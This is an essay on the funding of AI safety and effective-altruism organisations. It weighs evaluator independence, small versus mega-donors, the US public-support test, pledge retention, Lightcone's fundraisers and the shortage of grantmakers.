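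Organisations that evaluate AI companies' models have a further reason to care about who funds them, since their findings are of little use if nobody trusts them. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to an earlier fundraising notice in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the EA Forum, METR then welcomed gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR reportedly cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation either, because the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

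METR therefore cannot use much of the new AI wealth, including anything from Anthropic's thousands of newly rich employees. This makes a gift from a teacher or a doctor worth more to METR than to a charity that can take anyone's money. On its *Why donate?* page, METR credits its independence to "a wide range of independent donors". But the supporters it names are mostly foundations, pooled funds and wealthy individuals, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's example shows that an evaluator can avoid AI companies' money without a large base of small donors.

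Critics doubt that this is independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties among AI companies, EA funders and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move among all three. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic, and METR has received grants recommended by his Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil investors used their own charity to fund the groups that inspected oil companies.

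The map does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Bak-Coleman replies that independence also depends on how things look from outside. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy sets a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. By that standard, an investor's money is a problem even if the investor never interferes, and transferring the shares to a charity may not fully solve it.

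Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If donors' wealth is in AI shares, a crash in those shares would cut outside investigators' budgets just when the companies were under pressure to save money, perhaps on safety. A damaging report could also make its own funders poorer, though few reports are likely to move a trillion-dollar company's share price much. Stan's claim fits the expected new money better than existing funding, because evaluators also have donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere. Small donors with no AI shares would make evaluators' budgets less dependent on AI valuations, if there were enough of them.

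Evaluators have other ways to pay for their work. Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates a market rate, but accepts no other grants or investments from them and no payment that depends on the result. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator can meet that condition and still depend on donors who hold equity. A levy on all large AI companies, distributed by a body they don't control, could raise far more than small donors are likely to give.

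### Donors who copy the mega-donor

More donors add little independence if they all follow the same advice. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda raised this objection in the discussion under Rowe's post. He earned enough to be a mid-sized donor but would hesitate to fund an organisation that Open Philanthropy had rejected or dropped unless he understood why and felt comfortable disagreeing. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff had probably spent more time on the question than he had. He also worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many donors can each fund a project on their own, a harmful project is more likely to go ahead because only one of them has to overestimate its value.

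Nanda would feel this less strongly in technical AI safety, his own field, but still a little. Most mid-sized donors have no such expertise. If all of Rowe's 100 donors copied one grantmaker, their decisions would be almost perfectly correlated, and the charity would be hardly safer than with one donor.

Several people replied that a rejection from Open Philanthropy often meant little, because its staff were short of time and preferred organisations with a track record. Nanda agreed that small donors could usefully back new people and projects they believed in. He thought a decision to stop funding an existing grantee was stronger evidence than a rejection, because the staff had presumably looked closely before deciding. Another participant said most funders would privately tell a known member of the community whether they had turned a project down, and often why. This helps well-connected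 donors, but a stranger with $1,000 to give will probably not get an answer.

Someone else compared many donors to a market, where many buyers can judge better than a few. Nanda answered that donors can't bet against an overrated charity the way investors can bet against an overvalued company. His critic pointed out that donors can still move their money elsewhere, much as investors sell. Nanda accepted that crowds can be wise, but thought mega-donors were more like hedge funds and small donors more like amateur investors. On questions that take research, the comparison gives professionals the advantage. It is less convincing when donors disagree about values, such as how much animals matter compared with future people, because spending more hours on those questions gives a grantmaker no special authority.

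Other participants thought that if the problem was a shortage of expert judgement, more experts should become grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. That would improve its decisions, but one organisation would still make them all. Rowe suggested having perhaps five times as many funds, each with many donors and its own grantmakers and approach. Nanda liked the idea but expected it to take a lot of work. Rowe's proposal is probably the best answer to his objection, since an amateur can choose among several professional views without assessing every charity. This would only work if the funds disagreed with one another, and they may not if they all hire from the same small community.

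### Would small donors answer the critics?

In September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration targeted effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online campaign promoting AI that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Journalists made related accusations about money. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to backers close to Anthropic. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of philanthropies, nonprofits and political committees.

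A few funders pay for much of the field, as critics of the field say. That does not establish a common plan, because organisations that share a funder often disagree, and a funder may choose them because they already hold similar views. It also does not explain public worry about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from this growing concern.

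Some of the complaints are about staff members' family ties and past jobs, which having more small donors would not change. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no money from frontier AI companies. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small, and that former company staff were well suited to testing models.

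Small donors could answer the narrower charge that billionaires pay for everything, but only if they gave a noticeable share of the money. For example, a thousand gifts of $1,000 to Epoch AI would total $1 million, which would be too little, since Epoch received over $34 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026.

It also matters who the donors are. Rowe hoped that more donors would bring funding closer to the priorities of "the community", meaning people in EA. That would spread power more widely within EA but would hardly reassure someone who thinks EA has too much influence. Donations from AI company employees could make that suspicion worse. A group that wants to say it speaks for a wider public would need donors from outside EA and the AI companies, such as parents, union members or churchgoers, and would preferably give them some say in how it is run. Even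 then, it would represent the people who chose to give, who are likely to be richer and more worried about AI than average.

The best donor base for stability may therefore do little for legitimacy. A hundred people giving $10,000 each can keep a charity going, but they don't look much like the public. Rowe mentions the politician Bernie Sanders, who needed over 700,000 donations averaging $27 to raise $20 million. Sanders could point to them as evidence of popular support, but few nonprofits can attract a similar number.

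A broad donor base could also push a group towards whatever is popular. One reader asked Rowe whether organisations would have to appeal to a "common denominator" to keep more funders happy. An AI safety group might find that donors respond better to dramatic warnings or familiar harms than to slow technical research that is hard to explain. Mega-donors also worry about popularity, as Good Ventures' concern for its reputation showed. A mix like the one Rowe proposed for Rethink, with one large funder providing less than 40% of the funding, would limit both kinds of pressure. Raising money from more donors also takes time. When Rowe worked for an animal shelter, courting a single donor for a minor gift could take a year. EA donors were much less demanding, which made Rowe's plan practical, but recruiting beyond EA would probably mean losing some of that advantage.

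### The legal test of public support

The one-third test for US public charities also limits how much a nonprofit can depend on a mega-donor's foundation. The 2% cap on what counts from any individual applies to private foundations too, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures support over a five-year period.

Suppose a nonprofit receives $5 million over those years, of which $4 million comes from one private foundation and $1 million from 100 people who give $10,000 each, or $2,000 a year. The 2% limit is $100,000. All the individuals' gifts count, because each is below the limit, but only $100,000 of the foundation's money does:

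($1,000,000 + $100,000) ÷ $5,000,000 = 22%.

The nonprofit falls short of a third. If the foundation's grant stayed the same, the nonprofit would need about 183 such donors to pass. With fewer, it could still use the 10% exception if it keeps trying to attract public support and satisfies the IRS on other facts, such as whether its board represents the public. New nonprofits get five years to build support, and a nonprofit can sometimes exclude an unusually large, unexpected grant from the calculation. A nonprofit that fails may become a private foundation, which has stricter rules and less generous tax deductions for its donors.

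But the test is a poor guide to independence. Money from another public charity generally counts in full, and charities have long treated grants from donor-advised funds this way. If the same $4 million came through such a fund, all $5 million could count as public support, even though one wealthy donor had still directed 80% of it to the charity.

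## What it takes to recruit enough donors

Rowe hoped that EA could find 5,000 more people to give $20,000 a year each, which would raise $100 million a year for all its causes. Even if all of that money went to AI safety, it would be less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

Someone who gives away a tenth of their income has to earn $200,000 to give $20,000, which puts them well within the top tenth of US earners, a group that starts at about $170,000. One estimate from late 2024 put EA at about 10,000 people. About 1,000 of them were earning to give, and together they could perhaps donate $25 million to $50 million a year. In 2018 the median member gave less than $1,000. Rowe's target would therefore require many career changes or many new people.

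### The donors who already give

More than 11,000 people have taken a pledge with Giving What We Can (GWWC). Most chose its 10% Pledge, a lifetime promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. GWWC's roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations a year, or about $4,000 each, according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*. Rowe was asking for a quarter as many donors, each giving five times as much.

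About 900 people took the 10% Pledge in 2024, and growth of 24% in 2025 implies roughly 1,100 that year. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording gifts five years after joining. Recording is voluntary, but surveys gave little sign that most of the others were donating. At that rate, GWWC would need nearly 17,000 recruits to have 5,000 active donors five years later. Recruiting that many would take about 15 years at the 2025 pace, and most of the active donors would still give far less than $20,000. People who try a temporary pledge first are much more likely to stick with a lifetime one, so trials may be a better way to recruit.

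Recruiting donors also costs money. GWWC spent $2.3 million in 2025 and estimates that this produced $16 million for effective charities, or about $7 for every dollar spent. The estimate was $30 per dollar for 2020–2022 and $6 for 2023–2024, though the 2023–2024 figure was only $0.90 under the most pessimistic assumptions. In the discussion of *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (2026), Whitfield attributed the fall since 2020–2022 largely to costs growing faster than pledges, and expected some trade-off between cost-effectiveness and scale. If so, each new pledger will probably cost more to recruit as GWWC grows.

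These ratios count a dollar to any effective charity equally, so a funder who cares only about AI safety should expect a much lower ratio. By an informal count for the year to about the end of 2024, only $4 million of the $34 million that people gave through GWWC's platform went to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes pandemics as well as AI. If new donors divide their money the same way, each dollar GWWC spends raises about 80 cents for that whole category. A general pledge drive would then be a poor way to fund AI safety. A drive aimed at people already worried about AI might do much better, but GWWC's results don't show whether it would.

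Moore (2026) estimated in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about 86,000 people gave through effective-giving organisations in 2025, up from 69,000 the year before, though some may be counted more than once. Excluding Coefficient and GiveWell, these organisations moved about $490 million, up from $340 million. But the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 30% to 20%, so the amount stayed at roughly $100 million. Much of that came from wealthy donors through bodies such as SFF and Longview. Coefficient is also the largest funder of groups that recruit donors, at about $7 million a year, so recruiting other donors depends partly on Good Ventures.

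A few large donors matter a lot, even among pledgers. The ten who recorded the most in 2023 gave between about $445,000 and $7 million each. Together they gave at least $11 million, as much as 2,750 people giving the current average of $4,000. Moore found a similar pattern at nearly all effective-giving organisations. In 2025, though, the largest share of GWWC's total came from people giving $10,000 to $100,000, which supports Rowe's focus on mid-sized donors rather than very small ones.

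Charities in general have been losing small donors. NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base* reported that the number of donors fell at every level of giving in 2025, most steeply among those who gave the least, while people giving more than $5,000 a year produced the growth in revenue.

### Why most large grantees cannot diversify at once

Two years after FTX collapsed, nearly everyone in EA wanted more varied funding, but one writer on the EA Forum argued that arithmetic made this impossible for most large organisations. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied about $691 million of the $778 million that the writer counted as EA funding, or 89%. If every organisation's money comes from that pool, the average share they get from Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must also be 89%. A group with a budget below $500,000 can rely less on Open Philanthropy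 because it barely affects the average. The writer thought diversification was close to impossible for groups with budgets above $5 million.

Rowe's suggested limit of 40% from any one funder shows how tight this constraint is. Suppose some organisations keep to the limit and all the rest take everything from the dominant funder. If *f* is the first group's share of all spending, then:

0.4 × *f* + 1 × (1 − *f*) = the dominant funder's share of all money.

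With a dominant share of 89%, *f* is 18%, so organisations responsible for less than a fifth of spending can meet the limit. In AI safety, Coefficient's share was about 71% in 2025, which puts *f* at nearly half. The rough figures for 2026 imply a share of 56%, which raises *f* to 73%. Adding all of Rowe's $100 million to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient's share only to 53% and raise *f* to 78%. The growth of other large funders has lowered Coefficient's share by far more than that in a single year.

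Commenters objected to the assumption that all the money comes from one pool. The writer had left out GiveWell's $318 million because many of its donors don't consider themselves part of EA. Including it would have cut Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, although that figure may count some money twice. Donors outside the movement also support causes the writer thought only EA would fund. The charity Crustacean Compassion, for example, started in 2016 and got no money from Open Philanthropy until 2021.

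The objection is right, and also a reason to prefer outside donors. A dollar that a charity raises from someone in EA would often have gone to another EA project. An outsider might otherwise have spent the dollar on themselves or given it to a less effective charity. But an outside funder may take years to win over and may want work that suits its own priorities.

Organisations could also spend less. A charity that gets half its money from Coefficient would no longer need Coefficient if it halved its costs. Many EA nonprofits pay over $100,000 for jobs outside leadership, and some members thought $50,000 to $60,000 would be enough. Others answered that people who could earn several times as much elsewhere would leave or burn out, and that cheap arrangements waste the time of people whose work is valuable. Halving costs would probably also mean doing much less, which is a lot to give up for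 independence.

### What happened when Lightcone asked its readers

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley, has had to test whether individuals will fund it because most large funders no longer will. Its 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asked for about $3 million and raised just over $2 million by the end of the campaign. Later donations helped cover its net spending of $3.1 million in 2025.

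By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed $2 million for the next year, hoped for $3 million, and expected to close and sell Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations. By June 2026 the donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155, barely above the $1.4 million Lightcone needed to avoid closing. The total may be higher because donors could also give shares or large amounts of cryptocurrency directly. The page doesn't give the number of donors or the share of the money that came from the largest gifts.

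Individual donors mentioned gifts of $3,000, $5,000, $10,000 and $50,000 over the two campaigns, so mid-sized and larger donors mattered. One donor who gave $100,000 in the first campaign decided not to give in the second, partly because they had doubts about Lightcone's newer projects. Replacing that gift would take 100 people giving $1,000 each.

The donors also wanted different things. One would have endorsed giving to Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did any good, while another thought LessWrong immensely valuable but worried that new features could make it worse. A third suggested halving the salaries of the six staff, which averaged about $230,000. Lightcone responded to concerns about pay by saying that it aimed to pay about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry. Much of being independent of a single funder is dealing with disagreements like these. Answering them takes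 time, and the 2025 appeal ran to nearly 15,000 words.

Lightcone survived, but it had an advantage that few AI safety organisations share. Many of its donors use LessWrong, and several gave partly to repay the benefit they had received from it. A group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has no similar base of grateful users. Smaller appeals need fewer donors, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, sought $400,000 for 2026, which 40 people could supply by giving $10,000 each.

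Some fundraisers have grown by asking people to support a list of recommended charities. Moore reports that Effektiv Spenden, which serves German-speaking countries, raised about $35 million in 2025 after being stuck at around $20 million to $25 million a year. National groups of this kind together raised $64 million, up from $44 million. These totals cover all causes, so they show that more people will give when someone else chooses the charities, but not that those donors will choose AI safety.

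### Too few people to choose the grants

Many people who could give more don't have time to decide where. *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* (2024) describes a couple with full-time jobs who gave mostly to funds, although they knew that individuals could support some projects that Open Philanthropy could not. Comparing the options was too much work, and they would not have wanted to take time off to do it even if they had won a donor lottery. Firms such as Longview and Founders Pledge advised very large donors, but the couple knew of no service for people giving $20,000 to $100,000 a year.

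Such a service would have to be cheap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser spent two working days on each client and could serve about 100 clients a year. If each client gave $50,000 and the adviser cost $150,000, the advice would cost 3% of the $5 million given. That seems reasonable if it leads to clearly better choices than giving to a fund. It would be hard to find 100 such clients and persuade them that two days of advice won't get them the custom research a billionaire gets.

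Donors can also rely on what they know about people in their own networks, but this can strain friendships. People find it harder to disagree with a friend who might fund their next project, and the couple warns against turning too many friendships into possible grants.

Professional grant evaluators are scarce too. By one estimate from around the start of 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled in size in 2025 and raised its grants from $40 million to $140 million, with no apparent fall in what each dollar achieved. When Coefficient was hiring again in spring 2026, it expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Three or four of them could therefore direct as much money as Rowe's 5,000 donors would give, though it would still come from the same few fortunes.

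A former temporary grantmaker for SFF was puzzled that Coefficient was short of staff. SFF brings in people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants to organisations that seem good and short of money, and the former grantmaker could name five that might each use another $10 million. They argued that if grantmaking was that easy, Coefficient should have been able to find enough staff, and if it was hard, perhaps SFF should stop doing it this way.

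Coefficient said a good organisation might still have a funding gap because the organisation wanted other funders, because its extra work fell below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient's staff had no time to look at it again soon. Coefficient also wanted new staff to find founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes much longer than judging applications. A small gift probably adds most when a charity wants other funders or is waiting for Coefficient to look at it again. Outsiders can seldom tell why a gap exists, so it would help if Coefficient told other funders the reason more often.

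AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. According to Moore, Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk charities, although several grantmakers work in the area. GWWC checks whether funds choose grants well and recommends two that cover AI, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. As of mid-2026, it still relied on reviews of them from 2023.

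### What pooling gives up

A pooled fund lets thousands of donors share the cost of professional evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many to people whom most donors would not have time to investigate. Pooling can also make a fund cautious. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund looks for projects whose case a wide range of donors can understand, so it tends to leave out politically sensitive work, which is some of the work that individual donors are supposed to be better placed to support.

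Pooling donations also loses much of the benefit of having many donors. Suppose 1,000 people each put $3,000 into a fund. The fund's $3 million is fairly steady because few of them are likely to leave at once. But a charity that the fund supports still gets a single grant, and it can lose all of that money if the fund's manager changes their mind.

Manifund spreads decisions more widely, because each of its regrantors chooses projects separately. In 2025 it made 234 grants from about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient made 226 public AI grants worth about $400 million, an average of nearly $1.8 million. Manifund therefore made about as many grants with less than 2% of the money. It had one full-time-equivalent employee, not counting the regrantors' time. The regrantors may know the same people and share blind spots, in which case there are fewer independent opinions than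 regrantors.

One experienced donor recommended giving most of one's budget to full-time professionals and keeping a small part for personal choices. The donor thought some of their own choices were among their best gifts, but made them only after years of learning about the area. This split looks sensible for most mid-sized donors, especially if they divide the larger part between funds with different managers. Someone giving $500 a year should probably give it all to one fund.

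### More mega-donors, or more grantmakers

In *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, published within days of the FTX collapse, Lewars (2022) called for more donors at every level and for more ultra-wealthy donors. Lewars later founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, increasingly from technology and AI companies.

Recruiting the ultra-wealthy can raise more money than recruiting small donors. If Longview keeps up its pace from the first half of 2026, its AI safety giving will rise from $60 million in 2025 to about $350 million, with about 13 staff working on it. Matching that increase would take 14,500 people giving $20,000 each. In late 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that EA would find another fortune like Moskovitz's, since only about 100 people or families could give on that scale. Anthropic's seven founders have since become extremely rich, but much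 of the expected new money depends on the value of that one company. Advisers who want to make the field steadier should therefore put extra effort into recruiting wealthy people with no stake in AI.

Another option is to divide the existing money among more decision-makers. Some EA members suggested splitting Open Philanthropy into about five organisations, or letting many regrantors each distribute $100,000 to $1 million. Rejected applicants could then apply elsewhere, and no new donors would be needed. The organisations would duplicate some research, and less experienced regrantors might make worse grants. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when proposals are already waiting for someone to read them.

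The main obstacle is that Moskovitz and Tuna would have to agree. Open Philanthropy had reduced the money it gave to other EA funds to regrant. Critics still hold donors responsible for grants that others make with their money, and Good Ventures cut several areas in 2024 partly to avoid defending them. Dividing the money would also add little stability, because all five organisations would lose their income at once if Good Ventures stopped giving.
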